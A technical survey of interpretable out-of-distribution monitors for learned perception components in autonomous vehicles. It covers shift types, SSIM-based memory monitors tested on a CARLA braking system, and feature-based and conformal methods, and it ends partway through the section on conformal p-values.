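# Interpretable detection of distribution shift in learning-enabled autonomous systems

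## Distribution shift in learned components and what a monitor should explain

Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly rely on neural networks to interpret data from cameras and laser scanners, and some also use a network to steer or brake. Engineers train these networks on large collections of examples instead of writing their rules by hand. A *learned component* is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from such training (much of the literature says "learning-enabled component"). Testing can show how accurate the component is on inputs that resemble its training data, but it shows far less about other inputs, and no training set covers everything a vehicle will meet.

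*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs the learned component receives in operation. A single input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from the training distribution, and *in-distribution* otherwise. A *monitor* is a program that runs alongside the learned component, looks for OOD inputs and raises an alarm when it finds one. Many monitors output only a score. An interpretable monitor also indicates what has changed, in a form that a person or another program can act on.

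### A braking system trained only on cars

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Later groups have tested their own monitors on this system. It has two learned components. A convolutional network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. A controller, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force. The loop repeats every 50 milliseconds. Each run starts with the car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 m from a stopped car, and the goal is to stop between 1 and 3 m short of it.

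On test images from the same conditions as its 8,160 training images, the distance network errs by 0.56 m on average, which is accurate enough for that target. In one ordinary run, the car started at 96.84 km/h and stopped seven seconds later, 1.98 m from the obstacle. The training images covered rain settings from 0 to 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. In another run, the rain rose above 20 after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the one in front. Rain in this set-up changes only the image and doesn't affect the car's physics, so the distance error caused the crash.

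Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, changed the obstacle instead. The distance network's training data showed only cars ahead, by day and in slight rain. In 27 runs, they put a cyclist in the road, varying the kind and position of the bike, and the car hit the cyclist every time. The system's own output does not mark these runs as unusual, because the network returns a distance in metres for a bicycle just as it does for a car, and the controller brakes or fails to brake based on that distance.

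### Kinds of shift

In this example, the input x is a camera image and the correct output y is the true distance. The distribution p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each distance is for a given image. Training fits the network to one p(x) and one p(y|x), and either can later change.

In a *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) gives the example of a braking system that learned from daylight images and then drives at night. The images look different, but the relationship between an image and the distance to the car ahead stays the same. The heavy rain that caused the crash above is also a covariate shift. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli,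 2025) lists sources of shift besides weather: blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

A change in p(y|x) is usually called *concept shift*. Cai and colleagues produced one in the braking system by doubling the size of the lead vehicle. An object's size in the image is roughly proportional to its real size divided by its distance, so a double-size car at 40 m looks nearly the same as a normal car at 20 m, even though the correct distance is twice as large. As expected from this geometry, the network's initial distance estimates were far too short. If p(x) stays exactly the same, a monitor that only compares images with training images cannot detect the shift. In practice, p(x) usually changes too. For example, a double-size car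 at close range probably looks unlike anything in the training set.

The reverse case is *target shift*, or *label shift*, in which p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. For instance, local traffic might produce mostly gaps that were rare in training. When Cai and colleagues left every distance between 15 and 45 m out of the training data, the network made large errors on runs that passed through that range.

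The cyclist is an example of *semantic shift*, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes as a change in the content of the scene: new classes of object, new attributes of known classes, or objects that interact in atypical ways. Hodge and colleagues instead use "semantic" for any change on the label side, including both label shift and concept shift. Formally, the cyclist could also be a covariate shift into a region with no training data, because a bicycle at 20 m is correctly described as 20 m away and p(y|x) has arguably not changed. Scene content is still the more useful criterion for a braking system, because it distinguishes a familiar scene that the camera records badly from a clear picture of something new.

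Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, argue that designers need to know the cause of a shift before they can choose the right intervention. Similarly, Hodge and colleagues note that a vehicle may have to treat a blurred road sign differently from one it has never encountered. For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, they also distinguish two kinds of shift, following Nasvytis and colleagues. A *sensory* shift, such as nightfall, alters what the controller observes, while a shift in the *dynamics*, such as a change in tyre friction, alters what its actions achieve. The braking experiments simulate rain as a purely sensory shift. Real rain would also change the dynamics, so the experiments probably understate its effect on a braking system.

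### Single odd frames, lasting changes and feedback

Cai and Koutsoukos tested a monitor that uses a second network to reconstruct each image and scores how poorly the copy matches the original. In an ordinary run that ended 1.98 m from the obstacle, a speed-limit sign came into view about five seconds after the start. The network reconstructed the sign poorly, so the score rose, then fell again once the car had passed it. An alarm while the score was high would have been false because the braking was fine.

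A distribution is a property of many inputs, so one frame is little evidence of a shift. Yang and colleagues therefore count how many of the most recent frames look out-of-distribution and raise the alarm only when the count reaches a threshold. This delays the alarm. If the rule requires five such frames in a row, it takes a quarter of a second to fire, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 7 m in that time. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that at high speed, one missed detection in a single image can make a collision unavoidable. They ask how many consecutive misses a system can tolerate. The answer depends on the vehicle and its speed, so no general rule for monitors can set the number. Five frames are also too few to register slow changes, which need a longer window. Hodge and colleagues give the example of plants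 growing around an agricultural robot, which they contrast with a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse.

Standard statistical theory treats test inputs as independent draws from a distribution, but a vehicle's inputs violate this assumption. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, and a whole trip may pass in one kind of weather, whereas the training set mixes shuffled images from many trips. Sinha and colleagues point out that even an ordinary trip therefore departs from the training distribution. A test designed for independent inputs can give misleading results on such inputs; Cai and Koutsoukos warn that one such statistic would keep rising during normal driving.

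The second violation comes from the control loop. Suppose the distance network reports 60 m when the true gap is 50 m, so the controller brakes too gently. When the camera takes its next image fifty milliseconds later, the car is slightly closer and slightly faster than it would have been with a correct estimate. If the errors persist, the car reaches combinations of speed and distance that a properly braked car never reaches. Training data from properly braked runs will contain few or no images from those situations, so early errors can make later ones more likely.

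The same dependence appears when the style of control changes, even without an initial error. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose designers collected data with a slow, cautious flying policy to model how others around it behave. If the drone later flies aggressively while relying on those models, it creates situations that the models do not fit. The drone can also use this dependence to its advantage by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres in regions where data are scarce.

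### Operating domain, training data and model scope

An input can be unfamiliar relative to the designers' specification, the training data, or the abilities of one particular network. The specification, called the *operational design domain* (ODD), states the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as weather, place and speed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same idea for learned components in aircraft.

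Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD, so the developers need to limit where the car may drive or widen the specification. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the detector may never learn it if only a few training images show it, in which case the developers need more data. In the last case, the training data cover the sign but the network has still failed to learn it, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings worked poorly for this sign. More data may not help here, and the developers have to change the training.

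That last case needs a concept that refers to the network itself. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer. An ideal monitor outputs 0 for every input in D_f and 1 for every other input. This definition suits classification, but a distance estimator is never exactly right, so the equality must be replaced by a tolerance, |f(x) − Ω(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest error the braking system can tolerate. An *out-of-model-scope* input is one on which this particular model is not acceptably accurate, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Retraining the network changes its scope and therefore the ideal monitor. Nobody can build that monitor exactly, because it would need the true answer at run time,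 which would make the network unnecessary.

An input can be out-of-distribution, out of scope or a cause of error without being all three. In the braking run, the monitor flagged the speed-limit sign as unusual, but the sign did not impair the braking. The cyclist was both out-of-distribution and out of scope. Errors also occur on inputs that look entirely normal. Training data can also lie outside the ODD, as did about a third of the training images in a runway dataset that Dario and colleagues used.

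Dario and colleagues give each boundary its own monitor. An ODD monitor checks explicit rules, often using extra sensors such as satellite positioning, and engineers can verify and certify it. An OOD monitor examines only the input and compares it with the training distribution. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the network's internal values or its output for signs of failure. Under this scheme, many published "OOD detectors" are really scope monitors, since they read the network's internals. Their alarms are seriously ambiguous as explanations, because either a strange input or the network's mishandling of a normal one could have triggered them.

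*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) draws the last boundary, between in-scope and out-of-scope inputs, differently. EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the input, the output, and the *situation representation*, which is the system's internal picture of the scene. The paper proposes that an input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its predictions have been shown to rely. If a prediction happens to be right without those features, Guerin and colleagues count it as in scope, but the feature-based rule discards it. The feature-based rule is practical because a program can check it without the true answer, but its value depends on whether researchers have identified the right features.

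### Forms of explanation and their readers

A car travelling at a constant 100 km/h reaches an obstacle 100 m away in 3.6 seconds. No person can study an explanation and act on it in that time, so in an emergency the explanation has to go to another program, such as one that hands over to a *fallback controller*, a simpler and trusted replacement. People use explanations over longer timescales. Sinha and colleagues distinguish the single decision, the episode (one trip or task) and the data lifecycle, in which engineers deploy, evaluate and retrain. An operator supervising a vehicle works within the episode and may have seconds to respond, or minutes if the vehicle can stop safely. A designer reads the records afterwards and can take days. A safety engineer, who maintains the *safety case* (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use),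 works between releases and needs to know whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

The simplest explanation a monitor can give is a similar training example. Yang and colleagues keep a small set of real training images and show the one closest to the current frame. An operator can compare the two at a glance, and a designer can see what kind of scene the training data lack. This works best when the input is normal and a stored image resembles it. When the input is abnormal, no stored image is close, and the viewer has to work out what is different.

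Marked pixels can provide part of that explanation. In the cyclist runs, Yang and colleagues colour red the region where the frame differs most from its nearest stored image, and the red falls on the cyclist. When the differences are scattered over the whole picture, they show no marks and only raise the alarm. Such heat maps are easy to misread because they can represent two different quantities. Yang's marks show where the image is unfamiliar, whereas Cai and colleagues map the pixels that most influenced the distance estimate and give those pixels more weight in the monitor's score. A strange billboard beside the road could be bright on Yang's map but dark on Cai's if it had little influence on the distance estimate. An operator in a moving car, unlike a designer, does not have time to check which kind of map is on display.

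An operator can read a named factor, such as "rain" or "low brightness", quickly, and a program can attach a response to each name. But someone has to list the names in advance, and a monitor whose list covers only weather and lighting will either miss a cyclist or report the wrong factor. A monitor that describes the shift in a sentence, such as "cyclist in the lane ahead", doesn't need a fixed list. Hodge and colleagues report that Greer and Trivedi have already used a model that links images with text to monitor autonomous cars. A sentence takes longer to produce and to read, so it suits an operator with some seconds to spare or a designer sorting through a day's alarms.

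A violated safety property is the form of explanation closest to what a safety engineer already works with. Domain experts derive these properties by analysing the whole system, and the monitor reports which one has failed. For the braking car, a property might be that the gap must exceed the stopping distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a. At 96.84 km/h and an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s², that is about 45 m. If the monitor takes the gap from the learned distance network and the network overestimates it by 11 m, the property fails only when the true gap is down to about 34 m. The check therefore needs an independent measurement, but Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks often have no ready alternative to the network. In their view, moving the rule inside the network doesn't solve the problem, because a rule about neuron values can be precise and still give a safety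 engineer no information about the hazard.

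## Comparing each input with stored training examples

A monitor can judge whether an input is familiar by looking for similar inputs in the training data. Comparing every camera frame with every training image would take too long in a moving car, so Yang and colleagues compare each frame only with their small set of stored images. Each stored image, which they call a *memory*, represents a cluster of similar training images. A frame counts as in-distribution if it is close to the memories and as OOD if it is far from all of them.

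### The distance between two images

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel and average the squared differences. This *mean squared error* is a poor guide to what people notice, since a slight brightening alters every pixel and leaves the scene looking the same. Yang and colleagues start instead from the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which engineers have used since 2004 to rate the quality of compressed or noisy pictures. SSIM compares small windows at the same position in images A and B. Each window has a mean brightness μ and a standard deviation σ, and σ_AB is the covariance between the two windows. Three terms follow from these quantities:

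l = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)

c = (2σ_A σ_B + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

s = (σ_AB + C₃) / (σ_A σ_B + C₃)

The luminance term l compares brightness and the contrast term c compares how much the brightness varies. The term s is essentially a correlation, and it is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or very flat. In the original design, which *Understanding SSIM* (2020) sets out, the windows measure 11 by 11 pixels, C₁ is (0.01L)² and C₂ is (0.03L)², where L is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255. Setting C₃ to C₂/2 merges contrast and correlation into one expression:

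S₂ = (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The similarity at each pixel is S₁ × S₂, where S₁ = l. The index for a pair of images is the average similarity over all pixels, and it equals 1 when the images are identical.

A similarity score can be turned into a distance by taking 1 − SSIM, but the result breaks the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Take three plain grey images with brightness 100, 110 and 120. They have no texture, so only the luminance term matters. The value of 1 − SSIM is 0.0045 between 100 and 110, 0.0038 between 110 and 120, and 0.0164 between 100 and 120, which is about twice the length of the detour. Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, proved that square roots repair this. Both √(1 − S₁) and √(1 − S₂) obey the triangle inequality, and so does their combination:

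D = √(2 − S₁ − S₂)

For the grey images, the direct distance is now 0.1280 and the detour 0.1287. The change makes the distance only slightly less accurate as a measure of similarity. On 1,700 distorted pictures from a standard test collection, Brunet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.967 between the new distance and SSIM. Yang and colleagues take their distance measure from this work because they need a true metric both to estimate a density and to skip needless comparisons during the search.

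### Choosing the memories

The clustering method *k-means* represents each cluster by the average of its members. Averaging two road images usually produces an unrealistic image. For example, averaging an image of a car at 20 m with one of a car at 40 m produces two transparent cars, which a person could not sensibly compare with the view ahead. Averages are also sensitive to outliers. Yang and colleagues therefore represent each cluster by its *medoid*, the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. A medoid is always a real training image.

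For a training set of n images s₁ to s_n, a good set M of r memories has a low total cost:

Cost(M) = Σᵢ min_{m in M} D(m, sᵢ)

The method aims to choose memories that minimise the sum of the distances from each training image to its nearest memory. The standard algorithm for this, Partitioning Around Medoids, takes time proportional to n²r² in its plain form, where n is the number of training images and r is the number of memories. For 4,488 images and 145 memories, that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps, too many for image data, so the method approximates the answer in two stages.

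First, the algorithm picks a training image at random, makes it a memory, and removes every other image within a distance d of it. It repeats this with the remaining images until none are left. Every training image then lies within d of some memory, and no two memories are closer than d. The designer sets d, and the number of memories follows from it. If the images are all more than d apart, each one becomes a memory, and the method doesn't reduce the number of images to store.

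The second stage improves this set by trial and error. It swaps one memory for a training image outside the set, recomputes the cost, and keeps the swap only if the cost falls. With 145 memories there are about 630,000 possible swaps, and fully evaluating one candidate set requires r × n distance calculations, about 650,000. The algorithm therefore tries a fixed number of swaps, restarts from a new random covering, and in the end keeps the set with the lowest cost. The procedure is a variant of CLARANS, a randomised search for clustering large datasets.

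The swaps can leave a training image without a memory within d, because they lower the total distance and the published algorithm does not check that every image stays covered. A rare but legitimate scene adds little to the total, so a swap may replace its memory with one that better represents a crowded cluster. The monitor could then flag that scene in operation even though the training data contain it. A designer could prevent this by rejecting any swap that leaves an image uncovered.

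### From distances to an alarm

During driving, the monitor finds the k memories nearest to the new frame x and estimates how densely the training data fill that region:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ K_h(D(x, mⱼ)), summed over the k nearest memories

The *kernel* K_h turns a distance into a contribution that shrinks as the distance grows. Yang and colleagues use the Epanechnikov kernel, K_h(u) = (3/4h)(1 − u²/h²), which drops to zero at the distance h, the bandwidth. They chose it because SSIM distances become much less informative beyond a certain size. The weight wⱼ is the number of training images in the cluster of mⱼ, divided by the total number in all k clusters. If f(x) falls below a threshold α, the monitor flags the frame.

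These weights compare the k nearest clusters only with one another. If k is 1, the weight is always 1, and a memory that represents a single unusual training image counts as much as one that represents a thousand images. The score therefore depends more on how close a frame is to the training data than on how common such scenes were. In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) drop the density and feed the distance to the closest memory into a test with a bounded false-alarm rate.

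The triangle inequality can shorten the search. The designer stores the distances between all pairs of memories in advance. After measuring D(x, mᵢ), the monitor can calculate a lower bound on D(x, mⱼ), which is |D(mᵢ, mⱼ) − D(x, mᵢ)|. If this bound exceeds h, mⱼ contributes nothing to the density, and the monitor can skip it without comparing pixels.

The alarm sounds when at least τ of the last W frames are flagged. With W = 5 and τ = 5, five frames in a row must be flagged. With W = 10 and τ = 5, any five of the last ten are enough, so a single unflagged frame doesn't restart the count.

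### A worked example with invented distances

All the numbers in this example are invented. A monitor has four memories and uses k = 2, h = 0.5 and α = 0.9. It receives an ordinary frame with a car far ahead, and later a frame with a cyclist in the lane.

| Memory | Scene | Images in cluster | Distance from the ordinary frame | Distance from the cyclist frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Car far ahead, dry | 50 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
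| m₂ | Car at middle distance, dry | 30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| m₃ | Car far ahead, light rain | 20 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| m₄ | Car filling the view | 10 | skipped | 0.55 |

For the ordinary frame, the monitor measures a distance of 0.10 to m₁. The stored distance between m₁ and m₄ is 0.70, so the frame is at least 0.60 from m₄. That is beyond h, so the monitor skips the comparison with m₄. The two nearest memories are m₁ and m₃, with weights 50/70 and 20/70. Their kernel values are 1.44 and 0.96, so the density is 0.71 × 1.44 + 0.29 × 0.96, or about 1.30. This is above 0.9, so the frame passes.

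The cyclist frame is 0.42 from m₁. The lower bound for m₄ is now only 0.28, so the monitor has to compare the frame with m₄ directly. Pruning tends to help least on frames like this, because a frame that is far from every memory gives weak bounds. The nearest memories are m₂ and m₁, with weights 30/80 and 50/80 and kernel values 0.54 and 0.44. The density is about 0.48, and the monitor flags the frame. If W is 5 and τ is 3, the alarm sounds if the monitor also flagged two of the previous four frames.

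### Making the explanation

For a frame that passes, the explanation is the closest memory. In the example, the operator would see m₁ beside the ordinary frame, with a car far ahead in both. For a flagged frame, the monitor uses the closest memory to make a heat map. This is possible because SSIM produces a map with one value per pixel, and the overall index is the mean of that map, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) describes. The monitor computes the map between the frame and its closest memory, converts it to dissimilarity, and paints every pixel above a threshold red. It compares the invented cyclist frame with m₂. If the values are near 0.1 for the road and sky and near 0.8 around the cyclist, a threshold of 0.5 turns only the area around the cyclist red.

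The red area marks differences between the frame and the memory m₂, including those caused by objects that appear only in the memory. Where m₂ has a car and the frame has empty road, the marks may cover the outline of the absent car as well as the cyclist, and a reader who cannot see the memory cannot tell them apart. Showing both images together reduces the problem. The map also explains only part of the score when k is greater than 1, because the density depends on several memories and their cluster sizes, while the map uses only the closest memory.

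Some memory is always the closest, even if it is far from the input. In thick fog or at night, the frame differs from every memory almost everywhere, and the choice between two distant memories may depend on irrelevant details. Yang and colleagues leave out the marks in this case, though their heat-map algorithm has no rule for deciding when differences are scattered. The score is also uninformative here. The Epanechnikov kernel gives zero beyond the bandwidth, so moderate fog and total darkness can both have a density of exactly 0. A designer who wants to know how far conditions have drifted would need the raw distance. The marks are most useful for new objects and other local changes, because rain, fog and darkness affect the whole picture.

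### Results in the braking simulator

Yang and colleagues tested the monitor on the CARLA braking system. Their 4,488 training images came from daytime runs with a car ahead and a rain setting of 0 to 10, a narrower range than Cai and Koutsoukos used for their distance network. The algorithm reduced these images to 145 memories with d = 0.2 and to 36 with d = 0.3. The rain test used 26 normal recordings and 74 in which the rain gradually rose above 20. The other tests used 27 recordings each of increasing fog, increasing darkness, and a bicycle in the road. A recording counted as detected if the alarm sounded.

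| Memories | W, τ | α | False alarms, normal runs | Missed, heavy rain | Missed, bicycles | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 5, 5 | 0.92 | 0 of 26 | 2 of 74 | 0 of 27 | 21.4 ms |
| 145 | 10, 5 | 0.92 | 0 of 26 | 2 of 74 | 0 of 27 | 19.8 ms |
| 36 | 5, 5 | 0.78 | 1 of 26 | 1 of 74 | 2 of 27 | 6.3 ms |
| 36 | 10, 5 | 0.78 | 1 of 26 | 0 of 74 | 2 of 27 | 5.9 ms |

All four settings detected every fog and night recording. They all ran within the 50 ms between frames on a desktop graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. The smaller memory set was more than three times as fast but gave one false alarm and missed two cyclists. Missing a cyclist is more serious than missing rain, because the car hit the cyclist in every one of these runs.

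With four times as many memories, each frame took about 3.4 times as long to process, so the triangle-inequality shortcut apparently saved little time, if these runs used it.

The average delay in heavy rain was between 0 and 0.42 windows. A delay of 0 is possible even though the rule needs five flagged frames, because the rain rose gradually through the range from 10 to 20, which the training data did not cover, and flags could build up before the official start of the shift. Fog took longer to detect, with average delays of 5 to 11 windows. This may be partly because fog counts as OOD from the first frame, when it is still thin.

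Yang and colleagues chose W, τ, α and d empirically and reported some of the best-performing combinations for rain, so those rain figures are probably optimistic. The fog, night and bicycle results are better evidence because they reuse the settings from the rain experiment without further tuning. The false-alarm figures come from very little normal driving. Even if about 11% of normal recordings caused false alarms, a test of 26 recordings would show none one time in twenty. The training recordings last about six seconds each, and if the normal test recordings are similar, the 26 total less than three minutes of driving. The results tables also omit k and h, so they don't show the distance at which a memory stops contributing.

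### Small objects and moving cameras

SSIM averages over the whole frame, so a small object barely changes it. Suppose a frame is at distance 0.20 from its closest memory, and a cyclist then appears and eliminates the similarity in 1% of the pixels. The square of D is an average over pixels, so it rises by about 0.01, from 0.04 to 0.05, and D rises only to 0.22. A cyclist 1.8 m tall and 0.6 m wide, seen from behind at 30 m, covers only about 0.03% of a square image with a 90-degree field of view, although the SSIM windows spread the effect over a somewhat larger area.

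This makes the bicycle results surprising. Yang and colleagues count each bicycle run as OOD from frame 20, when a person can first make out the cyclist, and with 145 memories they report an average delay of 0 from that point. The cyclist should occupy few pixels in that frame. Every training run had a car ahead, so the monitor may have reacted to the missing car, or to some other difference between the recordings. The published heat map does mark the cyclist, but one picture isn't enough to establish what triggered 27 alarms. Runs on the same road with an empty lane would help separate these possibilities.

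Changes of viewpoint cause the opposite problem, a large distance between images that a person would call the same. *Understanding SSIM* gives the extreme example of inverting a fine black-and-white checkerboard, which is the same as moving it by one pixel. A viewer can hardly see the change, yet the correlation term falls to −0.996, its lowest possible value. Railings, gravel and foliage are less regular, but they also lose their pixel-by-pixel match when the camera moves sideways or the road bends. A wavelet-based version of the index tolerates small shifts and rotations better and might allow fewer memories. However, the proof by Brunet and colleagues concerns the ordinary version, so the shortcut in the search would need its own justification.

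The luminance term exaggerates small differences between dark pixels. A person cannot see the difference between pixel values of 0 and 2 out of 255, but their luminance similarity is only about 0.62. The same difference between 253 and 255 gives more than 0.9999. In a night scene, slight sensor noise in the black areas could therefore add more to the distance than a real change in the bright ones, and a heat map could mark patches that look uniformly black to its reader. The comparison can also miss differences in colour, because two visibly different colours can score about 0.99 if a program converts both images to grey first.

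Yang and colleagues justify using SSIM on the grounds that it measures similarity as people see it. The monitor's explanation depends on this, because an operator has to agree that the closest memory looks similar to the input. The evidence is mixed. Brunet and colleagues report that SSIM and its relatives match people's quality ratings much better than mean squared error does. *Understanding SSIM* cites work showing that local mean squared error predicts SSIM almost completely (coefficient of determination between 0.93 and 1.0), and argues that SSIM's claim to model perception is weak. For this monitor, the evidence on both sides is indirect, because the ratings concern damaged copies of one picture, such as blurred or noisy ones, whereas the monitor compares two different moments on a road. A direct test would be to ask drivers to choose the most similar memory and count how often SSIM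 ranks the same one highest.

### How the memory set grows

In the simulator, more data of the same kind hardly increased the number of memories. With d = 0.2, the 2022 experiment reduced 4,488 images to 145 memories. The 2024 version by Yang and colleagues reduced about 2,000 images from the same dataset to 141 memories in roughly ten minutes. Once the memories cover the driving conditions, further images are close enough to an existing memory that they don't need a new one, so the number of memories depends mainly on how varied the driving is.

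The increase from 36 memories to 145 gives a rough idea of that variety. If a dataset varies in p independent ways, shrinking d from 0.3 to 0.2 should multiply the number of memories by about 1.5 to the power p. The actual factor was 4, which corresponds to a p of about 3.4. That is plausible for short runs on a simulated road, where little varies except the distance to the obstacle and the weather. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two data points. By the same formula, if real driving varied in ten independent ways, the same reduction in d would multiply the number of memories by almost 60.

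The time between frames sets a limit long before that. At about 0.14 ms per memory, the graphics card from the experiment could compare a frame with around 350 memories in 50 ms, with no time left for other work. Comparing a frame with all 4,488 training images would take over 600 ms. For a city with bends, junctions, shadows and many kinds of vehicle, a designer could raise d to keep the set small, but the 36-memory results suggest that the monitor would then start to miss cyclists. The designer could also use separate memory sets for different roads or times of day, if the vehicle can reliably select the right one.

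### Replacing pixels with pretrained features

Many newer monitors compare *embeddings* instead of pixels. An embedding, or feature vector, is the list of numbers that a neural network produces for an image. Networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large and varied collections of images, with paired text for CLIP and without text for DINOv2. Their embeddings tend to be close for scenes with similar content even when the pixels don't line up, so comparing embeddings tends to be less sensitive to viewpoint than SSIM.

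Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested such features on real and synthetic road images, using Cityscapes street scenes as the main training data. One of their monitors resembles the memory method but averages the similarity between a new frame and every training image. With CLIP features, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on frames with unexpected objects on the road. AUROC is the chance that a random normal frame is rated more normal than a random strange one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal frames, 24% of the strange frames also passed as normal. The best result, 16%, came from the text-guided object detector Grounding DINO with a more elaborate model of the feature density.

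How the network was trained made a clear difference. With the same type of network and the same density model, CLIP features scored 0.90 on unexpected objects, while features from training on the older ImageNet collection scored 0.76. In heavy synthetic fog, ImageNet features did better, scoring 0.92 to CLIP's 0.85. Even the strongest combination, which detected heavy synthetic fog perfectly, let about a third of real rainy frames pass as normal. Features that emphasise what is in a scene may be less sensitive to how the camera records it, which would help in detecting objects such as the cyclist but make rain harder to detect.

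This accuracy comes with a loss of explanation, because the monitors output a single score for the whole frame. An average similarity to thousands of images doesn't single out any one of them, and it can also be low for a rare scene that the training data do contain. Keser and colleagues speed up the method by comparing the frame with the mean feature vector, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of training images. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) likewise stores the mean features of each class at several layers of a network. As with a mean of images, no photograph corresponds to a mean of feature vectors, so there is no training image to show.

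This loss is avoidable. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor that clusters CLIP embeddings and flags images outside every cluster. If its designers chose medoids in the embedding space, each cluster would again have a real image as its representative. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) also maps nearby embeddings back to the original training images, retrieving the closest examples of the predicted class and of other classes. This takes almost no extra computation, since the detector has already computed the distances. The demonstration uses handwritten digits. A distance estimator has no classes, so a braking system would need a substitute for the examples from other classes, perhaps the closest training image with a very different true distance.

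Other monitors show where an anomaly is but don't provide a training example for comparison. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) accelerates a detector that divides the image into small patches and computes a DINOv2 or DINOv3 feature vector for each. Training condenses the patches of each class, such as road or car, into 1,000 prototypes. In operation, the detector measures the distance from each patch to the nearest prototype of every class, combines this distance with a class score from a small network, and marks the patch as anomalous if no class explains it well. The result is a map of the image, much like the red pixels of the memory method. The prototypes are cluster centres of feature vectors, computed with a variant of k-means, so a person cannot look at them. *Finding Dino* (2024) also stores prototypes built on pretrained features, for 19 road-scene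 classes, and finds unknown objects without further training.

Such maps are no longer too slow to use. De Martino and colleagues raised the rate from about 4 frames per second to 75 on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer meant for use inside machines. Accuracy depends heavily on which part of the image is evaluated. The DINOv2 version was tested on a dataset of small obstacles on roads and scored by average precision, which rewards finding the obstacles without marking normal pixels. It reached 87% when only the road area was counted, but 0.2% over the full image. There, a threshold that found 95% of the anomalous pixels also marked 70% of the normal ones, so an operator would see most of the picture marked. The detector therefore needs another component to locate the road, and that component may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions. The accuracy figures also come from images 2,048 pixels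 wide and the speeds from images reduced to 640, so they don't describe the same set-up.

A monitor that stores patches of real images can show both where an input is unusual and which example it was compared with. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector that stores DINOv2 features for every patch of a few normal reference images. It scores each patch of a new image by its distance from the closest stored patch, and these scores form a heat map. Since every stored patch comes from a known place in a real image, the monitor could also display the matching piece of that image. The score for the whole image is the mean of the largest 1% of patch distances, which largely avoids the dilution that makes SSIM miss small objects. An image of 518 by 518 pixels has 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an object that covers 14 patches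 can determine the score by itself.

This design comes from the inspection of manufactured parts, where the camera and lighting hardly change. On a road, the strangest 1% of patches in an ordinary frame may well belong to a billboard or an odd shadow, so the rule that makes a cyclist stand out could also produce more false alarms. Storing every patch of 145 memories of that size would also fill the bank with almost 200,000 feature vectors, and each of the 1,369 patches in a new frame would need its own search through them.

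## Turning scores into alarms with a bounded false-alarm rate

The 2022 memory monitor flags a frame when its density falls below α, which its designers chose by trial and error. A designer who sets α to 0.92 can't tell from that value how often ordinary driving will trigger an alarm. With *conformal anomaly detection*, the designer first chooses a false-alarm rate, and a set of ordinary images determines the threshold. Yang and colleagues rebuilt their monitor on this principle in 2024, and others have applied it to quite different scores.

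### From a score to a p-value

Vehicles need the *inductive* version of the method, which does the slow computation before the drive. The designer splits the in-distribution recordings into a proper training set, which supplies the memories, and a *calibration set* of m images. Each calibration image receives a *non-conformity score*, which is higher the less the image looks like the training data. In the 2024 monitor, this score is the SSIM-based distance to the closest memory. The two sets have to be separate because images used to choose the memories tend to lie close to them, so calibrating on those images would make new in-distribution images look unusual by comparison.

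When a frame x arrives, the monitor computes its score a(x) and turns it into a *p-value*:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as a(x) + 1) / (m + 1)

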